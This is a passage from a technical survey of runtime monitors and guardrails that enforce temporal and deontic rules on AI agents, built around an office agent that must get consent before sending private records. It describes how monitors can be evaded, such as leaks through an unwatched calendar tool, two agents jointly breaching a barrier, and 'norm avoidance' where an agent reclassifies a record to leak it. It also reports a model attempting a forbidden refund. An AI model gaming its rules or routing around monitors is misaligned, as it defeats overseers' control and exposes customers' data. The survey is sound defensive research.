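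It isn't enough to test that a monitor stops leaks, because any stricter rule would stop them too, including one that forbids everything. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker require that the monitor's output always comply (soundness) and that the monitor leave compliant behaviour essentially unchanged (transparency).

The automaton also has to receive every relevant act. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to send a message, some deeply hidden, and that the definition of "send" has to cover all of them. If the office agent can put a customer's details in the title of a shared calendar event, a monitor that checks only the mail tool will miss the leak.

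Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. Schneider considers a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can block every action except providing the service, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor can block everything the office agent might do except obtain consent, but it can't make the agent ask or the customer agree.

Ligatti and colleagues show that monitors can enforce more properties if they can also withhold acts or insert their own. For example, a monitor could enforce a liveness property by holding a payment until the seller provides the service and then letting both go through, as an escrow agent does. If the seller never provides the service, the payment never goes through, so no violation occurs.

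The method doesn't suit every act. The office agent can't continue its work if the monitor withholds the record it asked to read, and the monitor can't insert the customer's consent. A monitor with finitely many states can also store only a limited number of withheld acts. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) reports that such monitors can enforce only some of the rules that finite automata can recognise.

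### Deadlines

Adding a deadline to an "eventually" requirement makes it a safety property. If the agent must obtain consent within three steps of reading, a trace in which it reads and then saves three drafts violates the rule, and no continuation can repair the violation. With the deadline, an auditor can detect the violation, but whether a monitor can prevent it is a separate question.

According to Schneider, whether a monitor can enforce a deadline depends on how the deadline is measured. If it is measured in the agent's own steps, the monitor can stop the agent before the last one, so the count never reaches the limit. If it is measured in seconds, time keeps passing after the agent stops, so stopping the agent doesn't prevent the deadline from passing.

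Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), make this precise by dividing events into those that a monitor can control and those that it can only observe, such as clock ticks. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this, because every violation is a login, which it can block.
- The system must deliver within three time units of a request. This is also a safety property, but a clock tick completes the violation, and the monitor can't block the tick.

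In this setting, a rule is enforceable only if every violation is already unavoidable at an event the monitor could have blocked. If a finite automaton describes the rule, a program can decide whether the rule meets the conditions for enforcement. This problem is PSPACE-complete, so the computation may take very long for large automata.

Even when stopping the agent prevents the violation, it may not achieve the purpose of the duty. An agent that reads a record and then halts will never miss a deadline in steps, but the customer has still not been asked for consent. A company can get closer to its aim by treating the end of the task as an act and forbidding it too soon:

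G(r → (¬finish W c))

A monitor can enforce this by blocking the agent from marking the task as finished without consent, though the agent may still get stuck.

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) notes that an earlier treatment of deadlines in the temporal logic CTL* couldn't handle repeated obligations such as paying rent. The simple LTL formula G(due → ◇paid) has a similar problem. It is true of a tenant who owes two months' rent and then makes a single payment, because that payment comes after both due dates. To rule this out, the formula has to identify which month each payment is for.

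### Can temporal logic represent real norms?

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL might not be suitable for legal norms. His example is a fictional privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence against the illegal collection.
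3. Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying the personal information makes up for collecting it. But the organisation never had permission to collect the personal information, so its collection of the medical information remains illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, who all agreed.

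To express the act in LTL, Governatori translates "φ is forbidden" as G¬φ. Taking permission as the absence of a prohibition, he translates "φ is permitted" as the negation of G¬φ, which is ◇φ. He also adds an operator ⊗ for compensation. Here ¬personal ⊗ destroy is true if the organisation never collects personal information, or if it collects some and destroys it at that step or later. The act becomes:

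- ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
- order → ◇personal
- G¬personal → G¬medical
- ◇personal → ◇medical

All four formulas are true throughout the organisation's trace. The first is true because destruction follows the collection, and the second is true because there is never an order. When the organisation collects the medical information, it also collects personal information, so G¬personal is false at that step and the third formula is true. The fourth is true because both kinds of collection occur. The organisation is therefore compliant under the translation, although the lawyers say it broke the law.

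Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016) reply in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic* that the translation is wrong. Permission to collect information doesn't mean that anyone will eventually collect it. Likewise, the third formula is supposed to forbid collecting medical information when collecting personal information is forbidden, but it drops the restriction on medical information as soon as somebody collects personal information, legally or not.

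They then classify the traces directly. Slightly simplified, their formulas are:

| Verdict | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order or (¬personal and ¬medical)) |
| Weakly compliant: every illegal collection of personal information is compensated | ◇(¬order and personal) and G((¬order and personal) → ◇destroy) and G(¬order → ¬medical) |
| Violation | ◇(¬order and (medical or (personal and ¬◇destroy))) |

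Every trace satisfies exactly one of these. The organisation's trace is a violation, because at one step it collects medical information without an order.

This refutes the claim that LTL can't separate the legal traces from the illegal ones in Governatori's example. But Governatori had already conceded in his conclusion that he had shown only that one formalisation fails. His remaining objection is that if people first work out which traces are legal and then write formulas to match, they have done the legal reasoning themselves.

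The objection still holds despite the reply. Section 3 of the act refers to permission, but the formulas of Alechina and colleagues refer only to the court order. Someone had to work out that an order is the only source of permission. If the legislature added an exception for emergencies to section 1, section 3 would automatically extend it to medical information, but someone would have to revise all three formulas. A shared definition, such as "allowed = order or emergency", would reduce the work. It would also move the reasoning about permission out of the temporal formulas, and a larger body of law would need a system that can determine which exceptions override which rules.

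A logic of norms is therefore suited to working out what is permitted in a situation, and temporal logic to checking whether a trace complies.

The formulas also have the problems of "eventually". A finite trace cannot establish that an organisation will never destroy the information, and one act of destruction excuses every earlier collection. Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit, and they suggest expressing the defence as "not read until destroyed", which is close in form to the office rule.

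### Teaching temporal rules to learning agents

Researchers have also built temporal and deontic rules into agents that choose acts by maximising a number. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which acts bring the most reward. Standard methods assume reward depends only on the current state and act, but whether an agent has broken a rule about histories also depends on what happened earlier. The usual solution is to run the rule's automaton alongside the agent and add the automaton's state to what the agent observes. The office agent would then observe whether the automaton is in Clear or Exposed.

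The earlier systems, from 2017 to 2022, worked in small games and simulations rather than with language models, but they show what happens when designers combine rules with rewards.

*Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) describes a simulated cleaning robot that knows the probabilities of events and plans in advance. Each norm is an LTL formula with a weight. At every step, the robot can keep a norm or suspend it. If it suspends a norm, the norm's automaton skips that step and the robot incurs a penalty equal to the weight. Later penalties are discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The weights are 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself, and 40,000 for not letting humans come to harm.

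When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the puddle to evaporate, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. When it finds broken glass and can't warn anyone, it vacuums the glass at a cost of 200, because leaving the glass for even one step has an expected cost of at least 5,001.

If the robot can warn a person who may be on the phone, it interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor forever. The expected penalty is 3.96 for the interruption plus 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for never having a clean room again. The total of about 104 is less than the 200 for vacuuming the glass. This result depends on the discount factor. At 0.995, the penalty for never cleaning the room would be 200, so the total would be about 204 and the robot should vacuum the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable. Their method also takes time exponential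 in the number of norms. Each norm can be kept or suspended at each step, so ten norms give 1,024 combinations per step.

**Restraining bolts.** De Giacomo and colleagues first circulated their work on restraining bolts in 2018, naming them after the device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The bolt has its own sensors and its own LTLf or LDLf formulas. It sends the agent only the state of each formula's automaton and an extra reward when the trace satisfies a formula. The main theorem is that the agent can learn the best policy for the combined rewards from its own observations and these automaton states, without access to the bolt's sensors.

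In the video game Breakout, the bolt required the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. An agent that could move and fire learned to do this within a five-minute run, and one that could only move did so within an hour. Neither agent could see which bricks remained.

A bolt influences the agent through rewards and doesn't block any actions. The agent maximises the sum of the task's rewards and the bolt's, so it will break a rule if the task reward is large enough. The bolt's designer therefore has to know roughly how large the task rewards are. The agent also breaks rules while it learns, so De Giacomo and colleagues train it in a simulator.

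In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues introduced the normative supervisor, a module that blocks acts that violate norms. It translates the current situation and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, a logic for rules with exceptions that Governatori helped develop. A theorem prover then determines which acts comply, and the agent chooses among those. If no act complies, the supervisor recommends the acts that violate the norms least.

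Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, also uses the supervisor during training, to punish the agent for each act that breaks a norm. The test is a small version of Pac-Man in which the player must be "benevolent". Eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which isn't benevolent, although it earns points. After 9,000 training games, the agents played 1,000 test games:

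| Training | Supervisor blocks acts in test games? | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| With punishments | no | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Ordinary | yes | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| With punishments | yes | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Punishment alone reduced violations to a sixth. Blocking alone eliminated them but ruined the agent's play, because the agent had learned to rely on acts that it could no longer perform. Neufeld compares this to finding out that a road is private only after driving to it, and having to turn back. Combining the two worked best, and the only remaining violation was an accidental collision.

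The supervisor can also represent permission in the way Governatori wanted. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat ghosts, the agents trained with punishments again ate 0.851 ghosts per game. Second-best rules remain a problem because training punishes the second-best act as much as the worst. The supervisor also evaluates each act only in the current state, so it would need an automaton to track whether the agent is in Exposed before it could enforce the office rule.

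Alcaraz's doctoral dissertation, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), builds on Neufeld's approach. In its architecture, π-NoCCHIO, advisors represent different stakeholders and weigh arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. The agent learns to do its task while following the norms that apply. Writing all these arguments by hand would be laborious, so Alcaraz also presents an algorithm that extracts them from data. Alcaraz tests the architecture on variants of a taxi-driving task, tracking both rewards and norm violations during training.

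Alcaraz also identifies a problem called *norm avoidance*, in which an agent games its norms, much as other agents exploit flaws in their rewards. Suppose the office rule has an exception for public records, and the agent can change a record's classification. It could mark a private record as public, read it and send it. Each act would comply with the rule when the agent performs it, because the exception would already cover the record by the time the agent reads it.

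A supervisor that checks only the current state can't detect this, but one that enforces a rule about the whole trace can. The company could forbid the agent from sending any record that the agent itself has reclassified, unless a person has since approved the change. The automaton would then have to track who changed the classification, because the agent should still be allowed to send a record that an employee has properly made public.

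## Rule languages for tool-using language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are functions that a developer has connected to it. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, and a program runs the tool and adds the output to the text the model uses to choose its next call. The office agent would have separate tools for reading records, sending messages, obtaining consent and saving drafts. A *guardrail* is a program that checks these calls against a company's rules before they run. What a company can forbid this way depends on the guardrail's rule language and on how much of the trace the guardrail keeps.

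### Why checking single calls is not enough

The simplest guardrail is an allowlist of tools. It doesn't record earlier calls, so it either always allows a given call or always blocks it. In the office example, a message sent right after a reading can be the same call as one sent after consent. The company can therefore stop the leak with an allowlist only by forbidding every message, as with a diagram that merges Clear and Exposed.

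Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove the general point with an example from software deployment. An agent may select an unreviewed version of a program, record a review, and route live traffic to the selected version, but live traffic must not reach a version that nobody has reviewed. Compare two runs:

- select, review, route
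- select, route

Both runs end with the same call, so any check that depends only on that call must either allow the unsafe run or block the safe one.

Zhu and Wang also tested an allowlist on 48 pairs of hand-built cases. The two cases in a pair share the approved task, the starting state and the tools. In the benign case, the agent changes or continues its plan but stays within the task. In the "drifted" case, it goes beyond the task, for instance by performing the steps in the wrong order or extending an operation to resources that nobody approved. For half of the pairs, they took the task structure from four public benchmarks but designed the changes of plan themselves.

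The allowlist let the agent reach a forbidden state in 33 of the 48 drifted cases. This doesn't estimate how often real agents drift, because Zhu and Wang put the drift into every one of these cases and no language model chose the acts. The 48 pairs also have only 25 distinct structures once the names are removed. The comparison with other checks on the same cases tells us more:

| Check | Drifted cases that reached a forbidden state | Drifted cases that ran to the end |
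|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of single acts | 33 | 44 |
| Check of the final state | 33, detected afterwards | 44 |
| Check of the whole trace and the planned continuation | 0 | 11 |
| Zhu and Wang's full mechanism | 0 | 0 |

All four checks let all 48 benign cases finish. The trace check still missed 11 drifted cases because the order of the acts wasn't the problem. In five, the agent used resources outside the approved task; in five, it relied on an outdated approval; and in one, it combined subtasks without the required evidence. A rule about sequences therefore also has to specify which records, accounts and approvals the acts involve.

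### Four classes of rule

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules for agents by what a monitor needs to know in order to apply them. With examples from the office, the classes are:

- *Action-local* rules depend on the current call alone: "Never delete a customer's record."
- *Relational history-dependent* rules depend on what came earlier in the trace: "Pay only into accounts that appear on an invoice the agent has read."
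- *Metric history-dependent* rules also depend on how long ago it came: "Consent expires after 24 hours."
- *Content-semantic* rules depend on what a text means: "No message may reveal what a private record contains."

The office rule fits the second class best, although it depends on the order of earlier acts more than on their data. It is also a stricter substitute for the content-semantic rule above, which no monitor can enforce exactly from a single trace.

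### Agent-C: conditions on earlier and later calls

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, keeps a trace of each call with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' own databases. An author builds rules from five basic forms:

- *Forall*: every call to tool A meets some condition.
- *Exists*: some call to A meets the condition.
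- *Before*: every call to A that meets one condition has an earlier call to B that meets another.
- *After*: every call to A that meets one condition has a later call to B that meets another.
- *Seq*: a call to A and a later call to B both take place.

The main example comes from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. The shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. For order details, Kamath and colleagues write this as a Before rule. Every call to get_order_details needs an earlier call to find_user_id_by_email, and three things must be true:

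1. The lookup found a user.
2. That user owns the order that the agent now wants to open.
3. The order exists.

The second condition stops a customer who has identified herself from seeing other people's orders. It compares the output of one call with a fact about the argument of another, which a list of permitted tools can't do.

In one test case, a customer called Sofia Li wants to return a camera and gives her order number. If the agent tries to open the order at once, Agent-C handles the call as follows:

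1. It adds the proposed call to a copy of the trace and looks up the order's owner.
2. It translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula and asks a solver whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
3. No later call can supply the missing earlier lookup, so there is no such continuation.
4. Agent-C rejects the call before it runs, and the model has to write another, such as the lookup.

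DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent against a policy written in English, failed on the same case. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer.

When Agent-C rejects a call, the way it gets another depends on its access to the model. With an open model, Agent-C discards the rejected text and has the model generate again from that point. With a commercial model, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a set number of failures, it records an error in the trace, which the model can read before its next attempt.

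Agent-C's check is a version of the dead-end rule, because it rejects a call if no lawful continuation remains. But its solver may assume that later calls turn out well. Suppose the company adds an After rule that requires the agent to ask for consent after every reading. Agent-C will always let the agent read, since the agent could ask later, even if nobody can reach the customer. The rule also can't require the customer to agree, because Agent-C doesn't allow rules to refer to the outputs of future calls.

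If the agent stops without asking, Agent-C marks the run as ending in error. Its proof of compliance covers only runs that end normally.

### The office rule in Agent-C

The obvious translation of the office rule, a Before rule that requires earlier consent for every message, wrongly blocks messages from an agent that has never read a private record. It also wrongly allows an agent to obtain consent, read a private record and then send a message.

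The trouble is that each form relates two calls, whereas "in between" relates three. If the calls have no arguments or outputs to compare, the five forms depend only on how the first and last calls to each tool are ordered. Consider these two traces:

- obtain consent, read, obtain consent, send, obtain consent, send
- obtain consent, read, send, obtain consent, send

The first trace complies and the second contains a leak, but the first and last calls to each tool come in the same order in both. So no combination of the five forms can distinguish them.

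Adding data solves the problem. Let the office system count how many private records the agent has read during a task, and let the consent tool return the current count when the customer agrees, or "refused" otherwise. The rule is then:

```
before(
  send(task=t), state(readings(t)) != "0",
  c:obtain_consent(task=u),
  u == t && output(c) == state(readings(t))
)
```

If the agent has read anything during the task, it needs a consent whose number equals the current count. The rule gives the right verdicts:

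| Course of action | Number on the consent | Count when the agent sends | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| read, obtain consent, send | 1 | 1 | allowed |
| obtain consent, read, send | 0 | 1 | blocked |
| read, obtain consent, read, send | 1 | 2 | blocked |
| send | none | 0 | allowed |

The counter, which someone has to build into the tools, now implements part of the rule. If a developer forgets to increase the count when the agent opens a record through the search page, the record can leak even though Agent-C enforces the formula correctly.

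### What Agent-C's 100% means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They added 17 hostile tasks in each domain, in which the user pursues something that the policy forbids. A run *conforms* if it breaks none of the specified policies. Across all 199 tasks, conformance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The separate results were:

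| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | With Agent-C | GPT-5 alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retail tasks completed | 76.5% | 80.5% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Ordinary airline tasks completed | 42.0% | 43.5% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Hostile retail tasks ending in harm | 29.4% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Hostile airline tasks ending in harm | 11.8% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |

According to the abstract, overall task success rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Weighting the ordinary retail and airline results by the number of tasks gives lower figures, 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5. Some of the gain may come from the definition of success, which counts a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the policy. If an agent used to finish a task by breaking a rule and now finishes it without breaking one, the success rate rises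 even though the agent finishes no more tasks than before.

Agent-C rejects every call that would break the formal rules, so full conformance to those rules is expected from a working implementation. For example, the shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. When a simulated customer demanded a PayPal refund for an order paid by credit card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own tried to issue it, and Agent-C prevented it. Full conformance doesn't show that the formal rules match the shop's policy.

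However, Kamath and colleagues' formula for this rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", no matter whose card it is. Unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card, the agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card without violating the formula.

Newer models have since replaced both. A newer model might break fewer rules on its own, which would shrink the improvement from Agent-C. The 100% figure shouldn't change, because it comes from the guardrail, but task success depends on the model, so the gains in the table may not carry over.

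Kamath and colleagues compared Agent-C with other guardrails only on the open Qwen3 models. One was DynaGuard. The other was AgentSpec, whose rules consist of a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. With the largest of the three models, the results on ordinary tasks were:

| Guardrail | Retail: conformance | Retail: completed | Airline: conformance | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
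| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies for both systems, so AgentSpec's conformance depends on how well they wrote its rules. Agent-C took about 44% longer per ordinary task than the same model without a guardrail (480 seconds against 333).

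Blocking one call at a time can change how often the agent follows each lawful plan, as Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) discuss in *Stateful CARS*. Suppose the office agent would answer a request without reading the record in 10% of runs. In the other 90% it would read the record, and then obtain consent before sending only once in a hundred times. Lawful runs that involve reading are then 0.9% of all runs, and lawful runs that don't are 10%, so about 8% of lawful runs involve reading. If a guardrail blocks the unlawful messages and the agent then always asks for consent, every run complies. But the agent now opens private records and bothers customers in 90% of its lawful runs, compared with 8% without the guardrail.

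### Sapien: a list of allowed sequences

An author using Sapien, the policy engine that Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sapien*, lists the sequences of calls that the agent may make. Sapien blocks a call unless the trace, with that call added, is the beginning of a listed sequence. The notation resembles that of dynamic logic, with a full stop for sequence, + for choice and * for repetition. The office rule becomes:

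```
( send + obtain_consent + save_draft
  + read . (read + save_draft)* . obtain_consent )*
```

In each round, the agent can send, obtain consent or save a draft. If it starts a round by reading, it can keep reading and saving drafts, but it can't send until it has obtained consent. If an agent obtains consent, reads and then tries to send, it is stopped at the third call, because no listed sequence begins that way. An agent that reads and then saves drafts forever stays within the rule, because each trace is the beginning of a listed sequence in which the agent later obtains consent.

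This version treats every call to the consent tool as a success, even if the customer refuses. To fix that, an author can store the tool's answer in a variable and add a condition that checks it whenever the agent tries to send.

Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien for policies that apply to one task. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first, and then lets it send money only to a sender on that list and only in a matching amount. An allowlist would have to permit any payment to anyone. Sapien also has constructions for tasks that are hard to specify in advance:

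- *Interleaving*: the agent can work on two subtasks in any order as long as it follows the order within each.
- *Holes*: if the user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, the policy leaves a gap, which Sapien fills with further rules once the agent has fetched the list.
- *Judged conditions*: a language model answers a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. This allows content-semantic rules, but without a formal guarantee that the answer is right.

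In tests with four models, agents under Sapien had task success rates within a few percent of those of unrestricted agents. Tiffany and colleagues then assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy allowed any sequence of actions that would carry out each attack. The policy ruled out 93–95% of the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Tool allowlists ruled out about half as many on Toolathlon.

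This test is stricter than Agent-C's, which measured what particular models did when a simulated user pushed them to break the rules. Unlike Sapien's test, Agent-C's counts a model's own resistance to the attacker in the guardrail's favour.

### Scoring the next step

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a more general form of rule, which they call "policies on paths". A policy is a function that takes the agent's identity, the path it has taken so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation, and returns the probability that the action violates the policy.

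The office rule can be written in this form as a function that returns 1 for sending from Exposed and 0 for everything else. An allowlist is a function that ignores the path. Prompt instructions make some paths less likely but don't evaluate any path, so they are not policies in this sense.

Including the organisation's state helps to detect plans that several agents carry out together. Suppose one office agent reads the record and passes the details to another, which sends them. The second agent has read no private record, so a monitor that tracks each agent separately keeps it in the Clear state and allows the message. Kaptein and colleagues describe a similar case in which a bank's advisory agent and trading agent together breach an information barrier, although each acts within its own permissions.

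Probabilities let a company treat doubtful cases differently from clear ones. It could block a message that is certain to break the rule and ask an employee to approve one with a 20% risk. But limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the risk of the whole plan. If each of 100 messages has an independent 1% chance of a violation, a limit of 5% per message allows them all, even though the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Kaptein and colleagues therefore relate the probabilities to a bound on expected violations across all of an organisation's agents. They offer a conceptual framework without experiments and list calibrating the risks as an open problem.

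### Duties, waivers and conflicts between rules

None of these designs says which rule prevails when two conflict, or when a duty lapses. AgenticRei, which Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026) present in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, has explicit forms for both:

- *Permissions and prohibitions*: any agent may read a public document, and no agent may delete a user's record. AgenticRei blocks anything that no rule permits.
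- *Obligations*: an agent may install software on a managed computer but must then notify the head of information security. AgenticRei tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it.
- *Dispensations*: these release an agent from an obligation in stated circumstances.
- *Priorities*: the company forbids exporting regulated data, but a permission for agents with a credential from its compliance authority overrides the ban.

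The rules can also refer to classes, so a ban on reading protected health information covers children's cancer records once the system's classification lists them as a kind of health record.

With an explicit priority, an agent that uses an authorised exception has done nothing wrong, whereas in Claßen and Delgrande's ranking, eating pizza properly was still worse than eating something else. The obligations serve a different purpose from the reparations in Prisacariu and Schneider's contracts. In the software example, the obligation arises because AgenticRei permitted the act, whereas a reparation is owed after a forbidden act.

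AgenticRei can't express the office rule by itself. It evaluates each request by the agent, the action and the resource, and its rules contain no record of what the agent did earlier in the session. A company would need another program to track whether the agent is in the Exposed state and attach that fact to every request. Joshi and colleagues report that the prototype answers requests in under 10 milliseconds, partly because its rules stay the same from one request to the next.

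| Design | What the author writes | Does the verdict depend on earlier calls? | What happens to a call that no rule mentions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | permitted tools | no | blocked |
| Agent-C | conditions on calls and on the calls before or after them | yes | allowed |
| Sapien | permitted sequences | yes | blocked |
| Policies on paths | a function that scores the next action | yes | depends on the function |
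| AgenticRei | permissions, prohibitions, duties, waivers and priorities | only if another program supplies the history | blocked |

### Plans that nobody foresaw

As long as the set of tools stays the same, banning some sequences can be equivalent to listing all the others as allowed. The Sapien expression for the office allows exactly the traces that the ban F(r;d*;s) allows when the ban applies throughout the task. Once the company adds a tool, the two rules no longer allow the same traces.

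A ban fails by letting a harmful plan through, while a list fails by stopping a harmless one. Suppose the agent gains a tool for creating events in a calendar that outsiders can see. Since d means "any act except consent", the ban still covers an agent that reads, creates an event and then sends. But the ban concerns only messages, so it misses the leak through an event's title mentioned earlier. Under the list, the agent can't create any events, even for a lunch, until someone adds the tool to the list.

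A company is more likely to notice a blocked task than a leak through the calendar, because the user will complain and the guardrail will log the call it refused. The leak may never be discovered. This favours lists of what is allowed where a violation does serious harm and is hard to reverse, as with payments or private records. Bans make more sense where few combinations of acts are dangerous and the agent's work varies too much for anyone to list.

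A list of allowed sequences is easier to write for one task than for a whole job. A standing list covering all of an office agent's work would either leave out useful plans or become so broad that it stopped very little. Sapien's small loss of task success suggests that separate lists for each task can avoid this problem, at least on its benchmarks. But a list can't stop an attack that uses only allowed sequences, and 15–38% of the Toolathlon attacks remained possible for this reason.

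Bans also combine differently from lists of permitted sequences. When two departments each add a ban, both apply, so a careless ban can block too much but can't permit anything new. If they add sequences to a shared list instead, the agent may follow any of them, so one careless entry can allow a leak that affects every department.

Zhu and Wang offer a third way to deal with an unforeseen plan, checking it when the agent proposes it. The user first approves a formal description of the task, including the permitted sequences. The agent may later replace its plan, but only if everything it could do under the new plan falls within what the approved task still allows. The mechanism checks again just before each act, in case the rules or the facts have changed. For example, an office agent that can't reach a customer could switch to saving drafts until tomorrow without new approval, but it would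 have to ask before switching to a plan that sends the record through the calendar. The method requires a complete formal model of the acts and their effects, and Zhu and Wang prove its guarantees only on the assumption that the agent can't bypass the checks.

A company can also combine a standing ban with a list of allowed calls for each task and require every call to pass both. The ban would then apply to every task, while the list would keep the agent away from tools that the task doesn't need. But the two can conflict. Suppose a user asks the agent to read a record and send a summary to a lawyer, and the list for that task contains only "read, then send". Once the agent has read the record, the ban requires consent before it sends, but the list doesn't let it ask for consent. The agent is then stuck in Exposed, even though each rule is sensible on its own. If both rules are written as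 finite automata, a program can find such a conflict before the task begins by running the automata side by side and checking whether any sequence of calls completes the task under both.

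## From a rule in words to a formal prohibition

A guardrail enforces a formula that someone has translated from a sentence, including any mistakes in the formula. The sentence may be ambiguous, and the translation can introduce errors.

### Acts by name or by effect

In Exposed, a calendar event leaks a customer's details. An agent that creates this event breaks a ban on sending if "send" means getting information to an outsider, but not if "send" refers only to a particular tool.

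Meyer's action negation distinguishes acts by name, so not-a can include a different act with the same effect as a. Meyer intended this, and he concedes that it may be controversial. Let e stand for creating the event, and suppose that s and e both lead from Exposed to Breach. Creating the event then counts as a way of not sending. F(e) is still true in Exposed, because V is true in Breach, so Meyer's logic forbids this leak as long as whoever drew the diagram thought to include the calendar event.

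On the relational view, an action is just a set of pairs of states. The pair (Exposed, Breach) belongs to s, so creating the event from Exposed doesn't count as not sending. But sending and saving a draft both lead from Clear to Clear, so saving a draft in Clear doesn't count as not sending either. To avoid this, the company would need states that record whether a message has been sent.

Stit logics describe what an agent brings about, without naming its acts. "Stit" is short for "sees to it that", and Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced the idea in the 1980s. At each moment an agent has several choices, and each choice leaves some possible futures open. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in all the futures that its choice leaves open. A common version also requires that φ was not already inevitable. The company could then forbid the agent to see to it that an outsider has a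 private detail. This rule would cover the mail tool, the calendar and tools that nobody has built yet.

This ban misses acts that only risk a leak. If one message in ten thousand bounces, sending a message doesn't guarantee that the outsider receives it, so strictly speaking the agent hasn't seen to it that the outsider gets the details. The company could instead require the agent to see to it that no outsider gets the details. That would cover risky acts but, like the strict prohibition F′, it would rule out every choice with any chance of a leak.

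Some rules are about the names of actions. "Send contracts through the portal, not by email" distinguishes two actions that deliver the same document to the same recipient. A description by results can express this rule only if the model treats the channel as part of the result.

A guardrail can also check what a call acts on, whichever tool the agent uses, but this can stop the agent from completing ordinary tasks. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) presents a program that uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules for blocking tool calls. In AgentDojo's tests with a workplace chat system, one of these rules blocked calls with an unknown recipient, but it checked only an argument named "recipient", so it never applied to tools that used another name for the target. A broader rule that checked every argument naming a target reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to none. It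 also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because it blocked calls to targets that the agent had found by reading, and many ordinary tasks require such calls.

Claßen and Delgrande compromise by keeping the names of acts but reserving the last argument of each act for a set of "aspects", as in close(door; {gently}). The term close(door; {}) covers every way of closing the door. Aspects can also be negative, such as "not with one's hands". If every manner of acting had its own parameter, a designer would have to foresee them all, and most would be irrelevant most of the time.

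Aspects normally don't change an act's effects. A door ends up closed whether or not the agent slams it, but slamming it is acceptable in a loud factory and not in a library. The company could likewise allow sending a record but forbid sending it unencrypted, even though the recipient ends up with the same text.

Aspects divide a named act more finely, but they don't group different acts together. To cover the calendar, the company could give both acts an aspect "visible to outsiders" and forbid either act when it has that aspect. Someone still has to list the acts that can have the aspect, and the guardrail has to be able to detect it. A log can record whether encryption was used, but it usually can't record whether something was done "gently".

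### What "and" covers

The sentence "Do not read private records and send messages" has at least four readings, written here in temporal logic over a whole task. In the last one, r(i) means reading record i and s(i) means sending details from it.

| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| Neither act | G(¬r and ¬s) |
| Not both | ¬(◇r and ◇s) |
| Not in that order | G(r → G¬s) |
| Not for the same record | G(r(i) → G¬s(i)), for every record i |

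Each reading is stricter than the one below it. Four short traces separate them:

| Trace | Neither act | Not both | Not in that order | Not for the same record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read Ms Ito's record, save a draft | forbidden | allowed | allowed | allowed |
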